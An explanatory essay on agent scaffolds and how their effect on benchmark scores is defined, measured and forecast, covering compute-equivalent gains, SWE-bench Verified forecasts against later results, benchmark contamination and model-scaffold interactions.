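# Forecasting and measuring the gains from agent scaffolds

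## What a scaffold is and what counts as a gain from it

A scaffold is the software around a language model that lets the model act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or load a web page. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out any commands it finds in the reply and adds the results to the text the model reads next. It repeats this until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Many engineers call this software a harness. The model is the trained network alone, with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets). One model running in one scaffold makes a system, which is roughly what people mean by an AI agent.

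Agent benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test a model and its scaffold together. A developer can therefore raise or lower a score by rewriting the scaffold without changing the model. For this reason, Starace (2026) treats published scores as "scaffold-conditional" estimates in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Anyone who uses benchmark scores to judge what a model can do, or to predict later scores, needs some idea of how much the scaffold affects them.

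Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, divide the scaffold into six parts:

- observation: what the model gets to see of files, web pages and program output
- context: which text goes into the model's next input, and what the scaffold shortens or drops
- control: the loop that decides when to call the model again and when to stop
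- action: the commands and tools that the model can use
- state: notes, files and records that outlast a single call
- verification: checks on the work, and rules for recovering from errors

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using public leaderboard data. Their list of scaffold components is closer to what an engineer would write or configure. It includes system prompts, documents that explain how to do a particular kind of task, calls to other models, and rules for choosing among several answers, such as a majority vote. Their data were too coarse to show how much each component contributes.

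### One task, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reason" and "act", described a loop that has since become a standard scaffold. At each step the model receives a context containing the task, its own earlier outputs and the results of its earlier actions. It then writes a thought, an action, or both. A thought changes nothing outside the text, but it stays in the context and so affects what the model writes later. An action goes to an external environment, which returns an observation.

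Suppose the task is to fix a date-handling library that crashes on 29 February. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the bug report, the available commands and the format for using them. The model replies with a thought (the fault is probably in the parsing function) and a command to search the code for that function. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it in an isolated copy of the code and appends the output to the context. On the second call, the model receives the prompt, its first reply and the search results, and outputs a command to open a file. On the third call it changes two lines, and on the fourth it runs a short test. The test fails with a new error, so the model edits the file again. When the test passes, the model issues a submit command and the loop ends. The benchmark then runs its own tests on the changed code and counts the task as solved if they all pass.

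The loop can also fail to make progress. Yao and colleagues saw their model repeat the same thought and action, and they capped runs at five or seven steps depending on the benchmark. Later scaffolds usually cap the money spent or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead.

### Changing one part at a time

In a plain command shell, the model in the example would have to rewrite the whole file to change two lines, or use a terse substitution command that gives no feedback. A file editor built for the model avoids both problems. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, shows the result and rejects changes that break the syntax. The system solved 18.0% of 300 real bug reports, compared with 15.0% when only the syntax check was removed and 10.3% without the editor.

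A scaffold can also shorten old context. File contents and program output pile up, the model rereads them at every step, and some are out of date after an edit. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five observations to one line each. When it kept the full history instead, it scored 15.0%. Shortening saves tokens, which leaves room for more steps, but it may remove something the model needs later.

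In the planner-then-executor scaffold that Starace tested on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions, the model first writes a plan without access to tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. Planning first may keep a long task on course, but it may also commit the system to a wrong guess about the date library before the model has seen any of the code.

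The scaffold could also ask for eight candidate actions at each step, have the model rate them, and run only the best. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has used a scaffold of this type called Triframe. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes a plan, then three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each command twice on a scale from -2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Rating can catch a mistake before it does damage if the model can recognise a bad command, but it cannot help if all the candidates are bad. Generating eight candidates also takes roughly eight times the output of one, before any ratings, so a system with a fixed output allowance gets fewer steps.

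### Defining the gain

Write P(m, s; T, B) for the share of tasks in the set T that model m is expected to solve when it runs in scaffold s with a budget of at most B tokens per task. The scaffold gain is

G = P(m, s; T, B) − P(m, s₀; T, B)

where s₀ is the baseline scaffold, the one that the new scaffold replaces in the comparison. Model, tasks and budget are the same in both terms. G has no value until someone has named s₀ and B, as a small invented example shows. The table gives the share of tasks that one model solves in three scaffolds.

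| Scaffold | At most 50,000 tokens per task | At most 1,000,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no tools | 6% | 6% |
| Plain shell loop | 20% | 26% |
| Eight candidates and a rater | 14% | 40% |

The rater scaffold scores 14 points higher than the shell loop with the large budget. With the small budget it scores 6 points lower, because it runs out of tokens before it finishes. It scores higher than the single call with both budgets, by 34 points with the large one and 8 with the small one. All four comparisons use the same model and tasks.

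The published SWE-agent results show how much the baseline matters. On the 300 bug reports, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go. It solved 7.33% in a plain shell, and 11.0% in the same shell with a worked example in the prompt. SWE-agent solved 18.0%, a gain of 15.3, 10.7 or 7.0 points depending on the baseline. Yang and colleagues report the 10.7-point gain in their introduction, but their results section gives a 64% relative improvement, which corresponds to the 7.0-point gain. Since SWE-agent's own prompt includes a worked example, 7.0 is the better estimate of what the interface added. Gundlach and colleagues measure every gain against a single general-purpose scaffold, and they write that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

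Differences in budget are harder to notice, because changing a prompt can alter how much computation a system uses. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in a coding agent's prompt to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small control program then resumed the run. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four model settings. Token costs also rose, and Rodionov does not claim an improvement at equal cost. The measured difference is not a scaffold gain in the sense of the formula, because the instruction may have led either to better use of the same information or to more computation.

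### Points, log-odds and intervals

All of these differences are in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 10 points, although it is also a 50% relative increase. Points are easy to read but misleading near the ends of the scale. A system at 95%, for example, can gain at most 5 points, however good the new scaffold is.

Log-odds avoid this. The odds of success are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds takes a system from 50% to 60%, from 90% to 93%, or from 5% to a little over 7%. The step from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 51%. Gundlach and colleagues use log-odds because a percentage point gained near the top often reflects a larger improvement in capability than one gained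 in the middle. The choice of scale can change a conclusion, since the same scaffold may help a weak model more in percentage points but a strong model more in log-odds.

A benchmark score is also uncertain, because the benchmark is only a sample of the tasks it stands for and the same system may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. The analyst does this thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval.

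A score of 18.0% on 300 tasks has a confidence interval of about 14% to 22% by a simple calculation. If the two sets of runs are independent, the interval is roughly 1 to 13 points for the 7-point gain over the shell, and roughly −3 to 9 points for the 3-point benefit of shortening old context. The editor's effect of nearly 8 points is therefore fairly secure, but the effect of context handling could be noise. Both scaffolds in each comparison ran on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably narrow the intervals for these differences.

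### Fitting a line to past scores

Trend extrapolation is a simple way to forecast AI progress: plotting models' scores against their release dates, fitting a line and extending it. Some forecasters replace release dates with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They can then express the improvement from a scaffold as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount.

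The best-known example uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. Analysts first model the success rate p on tasks that take a person time t. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

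log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = α/β. A second line relates the logarithm of the horizon to the release date. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and they noted that the pace since 2024 might be faster. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons themselves. Each point on the plot is a statistical estimate.

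Extending such a line makes sense only if the vertical axis measures the same quantity throughout. To keep the tasks consistent, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from its original task suite separately from those of a larger, later one. Scaffolds are harder to hold constant. In the 2025 paper, ten models ran in a basic scaffold, while o1 ran in Triframe and o1-preview in a related design, because those two seemed to struggle with tools. Staff spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the rest. Kwa and colleagues call this work elicitation, or bringing out what a model can do, and describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

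Using one scaffold for every model would not fully solve the problem. GPT-2 could not hold enough text to run in METR's scaffold, so the researchers assigned it a score of zero on the longer tasks. A scaffold that suits an old model may also limit a new one. Giving each model the best scaffold available avoids that, but the line then reflects progress in both models and scaffolds, along with the effort that went into each.

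How much this distorts a forecast depends on whether the scaffold's contribution changes over time. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving every horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. A scaffold that helps all models equally therefore distorts the forecast little, whereas steady improvement in scaffolds becomes part of the trend's slope.

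Some evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold does not always matter for this measure. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither of those commercial coding scaffolds seemed to give longer horizons than METR's default scaffolds for the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That check covers two recent models and does not show how much of the earlier trend came from better scaffolds. Suppose that horizons double four times in two years and that one of the doublings comes from better scaffolds. The fitted doubling time is six months, but it would have been eight with model improvements alone. The plotted scores combine the two effects, and separating them requires running the older models in the newer scaffold.

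## Two attempts to forecast scaffold gains, and how they fared

Two groups have tried to forecast how much scaffolds and related techniques will add to AI performance. One converted the gains into training compute, so that a forecaster could add them to the known growth in compute. The other fitted curves to benchmark scores and extended them to January 2026, so anyone can now compare its forecasts with actual scores.

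### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its first large training run. They call these post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds:

- tools: teaching a model to use a web browser, a calculator or a search engine
- prompting: changing the input text, for instance by adding solved examples
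- scaffolding: programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice: generating several answers and selecting one
- data: producing better material for further training

"Scaffolding" is a narrow category in this list. A scaffold in the wider sense also includes prompts, tools and rules for choosing an answer, but not data enhancements, which change the model's weights. Many of the tool enhancements combine scaffolding in this wider sense with a change to the weights, because their developers gave the model a tool and also fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to use that tool.

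The difficulty for a forecaster is that these techniques help with different things. One raises scores on maths problems and another on factual questions, and a point on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than a point on the other. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
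2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If a benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/b). An enhancement that adds 5 points has a gain of 10x on a benchmark where tenfold compute also adds 5 points, about 3.2x where tenfold compute adds 10 points, and 100,000x where tenfold compute adds only 1 point. The enhancement improves the score equally in all three cases, but its compute-equivalent gain depends just as much on how well ordinary training works on that benchmark.

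Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They mostly looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain. In one such case, researchers had a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) write 100 solutions to each maths word problem. A verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, then picked the best one. This combination outscored a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

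### The estimates and their weak spots

Summaries of this work put the typical gain at either 5 to 20 or 10 to 100 times the training compute. Both ranges have a basis in the paper. Its abstract puts most of the enhancements above 5x and some above 20x, while its discussion of limitations gives a figure of one or two orders of magnitude (10 to 100x). Most of the estimates are lower bounds, and a single technique can have very different values on different benchmarks, so neither range gives a true minimum and maximum. The table shows one or two examples of each kind.

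| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one group of language tasks; about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 |
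| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS (a tree-search agent) | Scaffolding | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and preferences) | Data | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1 |

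The evidence is thinnest for scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues list three scaffolding entries but found too little data to estimate a gain for two of them. The third covers agents, and its figure comes from LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a scaffold that tries several actions at each step, estimates which are promising and explores those further. GPT-3.5 running in LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. By common estimates GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 10.

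On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the same scaffold improves performance as much as about 400 times more compute would. LATS scored 71 and a ReAct loop scored 32, a difference of 39 points. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so they treated 15 points as the gain from tenfold compute and calculated 10^(39/15). They call the result very uncertain because they estimated the effect of compute from only two models. The two figures also use different baselines, a simple prompt in one case and a ReAct loop in the other.

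Some tasks have no compute-equivalent gain. A model without a scaffold cannot browse the web or run code, no matter how much compute it was trained with, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but in 2023 they found little data for that.

Several other problems push the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it makes the technique look good. Some of the larger models were also trained on too little data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. This effect can be large. The estimate of more than 9x for chain-of-thought prompting came from the PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained in this way. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains with a newer set of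 models, and other forecasters later read the same data as showing gains of around 1.5x on several tasks.

When a direct comparison cannot bound the points, the formula has to extrapolate and can produce absurd values. For a maths model that combined fine-tuning with a majority vote over many answers, it gave a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues judged some of these results implausibly high and reported a lower bound of 2,000 in their main table.

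Isolating the effect of a scaffold also requires a constant budget, but the running costs in these comparisons differ. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single answer, and the verifier used 200 times as much. Davidson and colleagues report the two costs next to each gain but do not adjust the gain for them.

### From single gains to a yearly trend

A compute-equivalent gain describes one technique at one time, but a forecaster needs to know how fast the total gain grows as researchers add new techniques to old ones. Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were concerned about models whose weights are public or stolen, because other people can keep improving the software around such a model for years after its release.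 They started from the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, added more techniques and put them all in order of date.

Lifland and colleagues then converted gains on particular benchmarks into gains on an "average task". They sorted benchmarks into clusters such as maths, coding and question answering, and treated five of these as the most important. If a technique helped in only one of the five, they counted a fifth of its measured gain, as a rule of thumb. They gave WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, a gain of 20 for question answering. They thought it would help somewhat with other tasks too, so they multiplied the 20 by two-fifths and entered 8.

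The next problem was how techniques combine. If one is worth 8x and another 2x, the two together might be worth 16x, or they might do the same job and be worth little more than 8x. Lifland and colleagues gave each technique a "composability" between 0 and 1 and used it as an exponent on the smaller gain. For a text-retrieval method similar to WebGPT they guessed 0.2, which makes the total 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. They combined the five kinds of enhancement in a similar way, using a single constant M:

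total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the gain from the kind with the largest total, C₁ the next largest, and so on. If M is 1, all the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. They set M to 0.6 after weighing some arguments and trying a few examples, and they call the choice arbitrary.

The result is extremely sensitive to that choice. By October 2023 their running totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The middle column of the next table gives the formula's results for these totals, and the right-hand column gives the growth rates that Lifland and colleagues reported.

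| M | Total gain by October 2023 (calculated) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200x | 0.6 orders of magnitude (4x) |
| 0.6 | about 45,000x | 1 order of magnitude (10x) |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million x | 1.6 orders of magnitude (40x) |

They considered all of these values of M defensible. The total differs by a factor of about 2,000 between the top and bottom rows, and no measurement shows which value is right. Lifland and colleagues found few papers that reported the effects of techniques both separately and together. Their one useful example came from HotpotQA, where they estimated 4x for ReAct alone and 400x for LATS alone. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but their estimate for the two together was about 1,850x, slightly more than the product of the separate estimates. All three estimates rely on the two-model slope that produced the 400x figure.

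Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments. They considered the "average task" ill-defined and said that an analyst interested in one domain should study benchmarks from that domain. They also noticed that their trend did not hold computation constant. They had meant to include only techniques that multiply the running cost by at most 100, but they calculated that LATS, the most recent scaffold they included, costs about 168 times as much as a single answer. The LATS researchers confirmed that figure.

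They also doubted whether gains should be measured in compute. Such a measure becomes hard to interpret over several years, because a very large value may only mean that more compute has stopped helping. It also has no obvious upper limit, although real gains must have one. For example, no scaffold would bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming. They tentatively recommended that later work forecast benchmark performance directly.

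### Forecasting the scores themselves

In a February 2025 paper, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified had the most public data of the three. It contains 500 real bug reports, checked by human reviewers, from twelve Python projects. Each system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Their method goes from release date to score in two steps. It uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. A model gains rating points when people prefer its answers, and more points for beating a highly rated opponent. The first step is a straight line from the release date x to the rating z of the best models at each time:

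z = cx + d

The second is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from the rating to the benchmark score y:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here a, b, c and d are constants fitted to past data, and e is the base of natural logarithms. A sigmoid keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%, and it becomes a straight line in log-odds. Combining the two steps gives log(y/(1−y)) = a(cx + d) + b, so the forecast assumes that the log-odds of success rise by the same amount every year.

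Going through Elo makes many more data points available for the line in the first step than a direct fit from date to score would have, because nearly all public models have Elo ratings but few have scores on any particular agent benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues tested this method on past data before using it. They sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date, fitted the method to the earliest group and predicted the next. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight, was 9.5 percentage points for the best models. Predicting scores directly from release date gave an error of 12.5 points. Replacing Elo with a statistical summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but they chose Elo because many of the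 newest models lacked those other scores.

The six benchmarks in this test consist of questions and short exercises, such as maths problems, and the systems do not act in an environment. The test therefore checked whether the method could track progress in models, and had little to do with progress in scaffolds. Some of its test periods were also as short as two months, whereas the forecast for January 2026 was made almost a year ahead.

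For the agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues built a deliberately simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and ran 17 models in it. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. When the context was full, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

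Not all of that 29-point difference is a scaffold gain in the strict sense. The top systems on public leaderboards often used more computation, and many included prompts written for the benchmark, with separate stages for finding a bug, writing a test and trying again. The difference was still too large to ignore, so Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast added other groups' published results and was meant to follow the best public system at any given time.

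Pimpale and colleagues predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. (Their introduction gives 55% and 85% for "early 2026".) On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. If so, the gap partly reflects how popular a benchmark is with scaffold developers.

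### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

The best model in a minimal scaffold did far better than the low forecast, and the best system did somewhat worse than the high one.

The SWE-bench team wrote mini-SWE-agent as a neutral way to compare models. It gives the model only a command shell, which makes it a good stand-in for the simple scaffold. In July 2025 the team announced that this scaffold had reached 65% on the benchmark with 100 lines of Python, already above the 54% forecast for six months later. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported that the team had just tested the newest models with mini-SWE-agent.

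In their survey, Guo and colleagues collected scores from that leaderboard and elsewhere. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of tasks with extended thinking, which lets the model write out more reasoning before it acts, and 74.4% with medium reasoning. It solved 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger open-source scaffold with a file editor and a web browser, and 80.9% in the scaffold of its developer, Anthropic. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists nearly the same score for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4%, from an independent run.

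| | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 74.4% to 76.8% |
| Best public system | 87% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 33 points | 4 to 6.5 points |

The high forecast missed by 6 points, within the error expected from the backtest. The low forecast missed by more than 20 points, over twice that error. The difference between the two forecasts, the paper's closest thing to a forecast of scaffold gains, was at least five times the actual difference.

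Sampling error cannot explain this. With 500 tasks, a score of 76.8% has a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 80.5%. If the runs are independent, the 4-point difference between the minimal scaffold and Anthropic's has an interval of about −1 to 9 points, so there may be no true difference, and one of 33 points is very unlikely. The scores of mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands differ by four tasks out of 500.

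The two simple scaffolds differ, which makes it harder to say why the low forecast failed. The scaffold from Pimpale and colleagues had more tools but capped each run at 50 messages. If the model's replies and the results of its commands each count as a message, the model had about 25 turns, so the cap may have cut off some runs that would have succeeded. Token limits probably mattered less. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.04 million tokens per task, around half the 2 million that Pimpale and colleagues allowed, although individual runs may have used far more.

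The models had also changed. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models whose progress came from larger training runs. They warned that models trained to reason at length, beginning with OpenAI's o1, might improve faster than the forecast. In log-odds, the rise from 33% to 54% is about 0.9, and the rise from 33% to 76.8% is 1.9. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, or Opus 4.5 in the older scaffold, would show how much of the extra rise came from the models rather than the change of scaffold.

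### How the gap narrowed

The survey by Guo and colleagues has enough results to compare the gap across several models. With GPT-4o, scores ranged from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. Part of the Claude range may be due to differences between model versions, because the lowest score dates from June 2024 and several of the others use a version released that October.

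For later models there are results in both mini-SWE-agent and the developer's own scaffold. The last column gives the difference in log-odds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best other open scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Developer's minus mini, in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 0.36 |
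| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | not listed | 76.2% | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The difference shrinks on both scales, so the ceiling on scores does not fully explain it. The gap between 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.2 in log-odds, and the forecasts of 54% and 87% imply a gap of 1.7. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts therefore implied that the advantage of the best systems would grow, but it soon fell sharply. It probably fell partly because developers began to train models for this kind of work.

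These comparisons are not controlled, so small differences deserve little weight. Guo and colleagues warn that reasoning settings, retries and model versions differ between the rows of their data, and that the developers' scaffolds are secret. Vals AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% in mini-SWE-agent, 2.2 points above the survey's figure and slightly above Google's own result. For this model, two runs of the same minimal scaffold differ by as much as the apparent benefit of the developer's scaffold.

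A scaffold can change while keeping the same name. SWE-bench cautions that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 looks for commands in the model's ordinary text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format.

The set of tasks has varied too. Some tasks do not run reliably on every computer set-up, so OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, leaves out 16 tasks and expects this to have a negligible effect on its scores. The effect would be larger if a system would have failed every omitted task. In that case, a score of 75% on 477 tasks would fall to just under 72% on the full set.

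Guo and colleagues also write that developers' scaffolds consistently beat the open ones. In more recent tests by Vals AI, however, two models scored higher in the open scaffold mini-SWE-agent than in their developers' commercial coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex.

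Both sets of results can be right, because they measure different things. The survey used scores that developers chose to publish, from scaffolds and settings they had probably tuned for the benchmark. Vals AI ran products that ordinary customers use, which cost much less per task than mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per task in mini-SWE-agent and $0.65 in Codex, and Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent and $0.67 in Claude Code. The ranking might be different if spending were equal.

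### Two kinds of progress in one slope

The high forecast came fairly close to the best score but, because of the data behind it, was wrong about where that score would come from. Each data point may come from a different scaffold, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge, so the slope combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

Suppose better models add 1.0 to the log-odds each year and better scaffolds add 0.5. A system that starts at 50% will reach 82% after a year. An analyst who sees only the best scores measures a rise of 1.5 and forecasts the same rise for the next year. If scaffolds then stop improving, the actual rise is 1.0 and the forecast is too high. If models also improve faster that year, the two errors may cancel and the forecast will look accurate. Something like this probably happened with the 87% forecast, since minimal scaffolds did much better than expected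 and elaborate ones added much less.

The low series avoids this problem because every point uses the same scaffold, although the scaffold's message cap may limit newer models. Neither series includes results for the same model in both an old and a new scaffold at several dates, so fitting a curve to either one can't show whether scaffold gains are growing or shrinking.

The high series also mixes different amounts of tuning effort, because Pimpale and colleagues combined results from their own simple scaffold with scores from public leaderboards. A model that many teams had worked on has a score from a heavily tuned scaffold, while an unpopular model may have only the simple scaffold's score. They made no high forecast for their third benchmark, RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, because nobody had published results from a highly tuned system.

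### The end of the benchmark

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. They expected this around March 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with low elicitation. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had measured ten models above 90% in mini-SWE-agent, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Models using this minimal scaffold passed 90% at least 16 months before the low-elicitation forecast and within the interval for the high-elicitation one.

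By then, a score of 90% no longer meant what it had in early 2025. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped using it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or the benchmark was flawed.

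OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions, a problem known as contamination.

These findings make the later scores hard to interpret. At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A test that rejects some correct solutions may still accept others. A better model may be more able to guess which solutions a test accepts, or the model may have memorized the original fix.

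OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. It later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had also risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a forecast is made a year ahead, its benchmark may stop being useful before the forecast date.

Contamination could also explain some of the narrowing between scaffolds. A model that remembers how the original developers fixed a bug needs less help from a scaffold to search the code or test its work. It would score higher in a minimal scaffold, and an elaborate scaffold would add less. The published scores do not show how much of the narrowing came from contamination and how much from models getting better at working with simple tools. Testing the same models in the same two scaffolds on bugs reported after their training ended would separate the two effects.

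## Why the same scaffold helps one model more than another

A scaffold's gain is specific to the model it was measured on. A forecaster who adds an old model's gain to a new model's score assumes that the scaffold would help both models equally. Statisticians call a difference between the two gains an interaction.

Suppose a new scaffold raises an old model's score from 40% to 55%, and a newer model scores 60% without it. If the scaffold adds the same number of percentage points to both models' scores, the newer model will reach 75%. If it adds the same amount in log-odds, the newer model will reach about 73%. The old model's log-odds rose by 0.61, from −0.41 to 0.20, and the same rise would take the newer model from 0.41 to about 1.01. The two predictions are close because all these scores lie near the middle of the scale.

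Neither prediction has to hold. The newer model may already do unprompted what the scaffold makes the old model do, and then it gains almost nothing. The extra steps may even get in its way, and then it scores below 60%. For an old model m₁, a newer model m₂, a baseline scaffold s₀ and a new scaffold s, with the same tasks and budget throughout, the interaction in points is

I = [P(m₂, s) − P(m₂, s₀)] − [P(m₁, s) − P(m₁, s₀)]

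| Newer model's score in the new scaffold | Its gain, in points | Interaction, in points | Interaction, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25 | +10 | +0.72 |
| 75% | 15 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 73.3% | 13.3 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 63% | 3 | −12 | −0.48 |
| 55% | −5 | −20 | −0.81 |

A small interaction can disappear when the analyst changes the scale, as the second and third rows show. But a reversal, where a scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's, remains in points, in log-odds and on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

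The same formula gives the change in the gap between the two models. In the last row, the newer model leads by 20 points with the baseline scaffold and ties with the older model with the new scaffold. An interaction can therefore change which model looks better.

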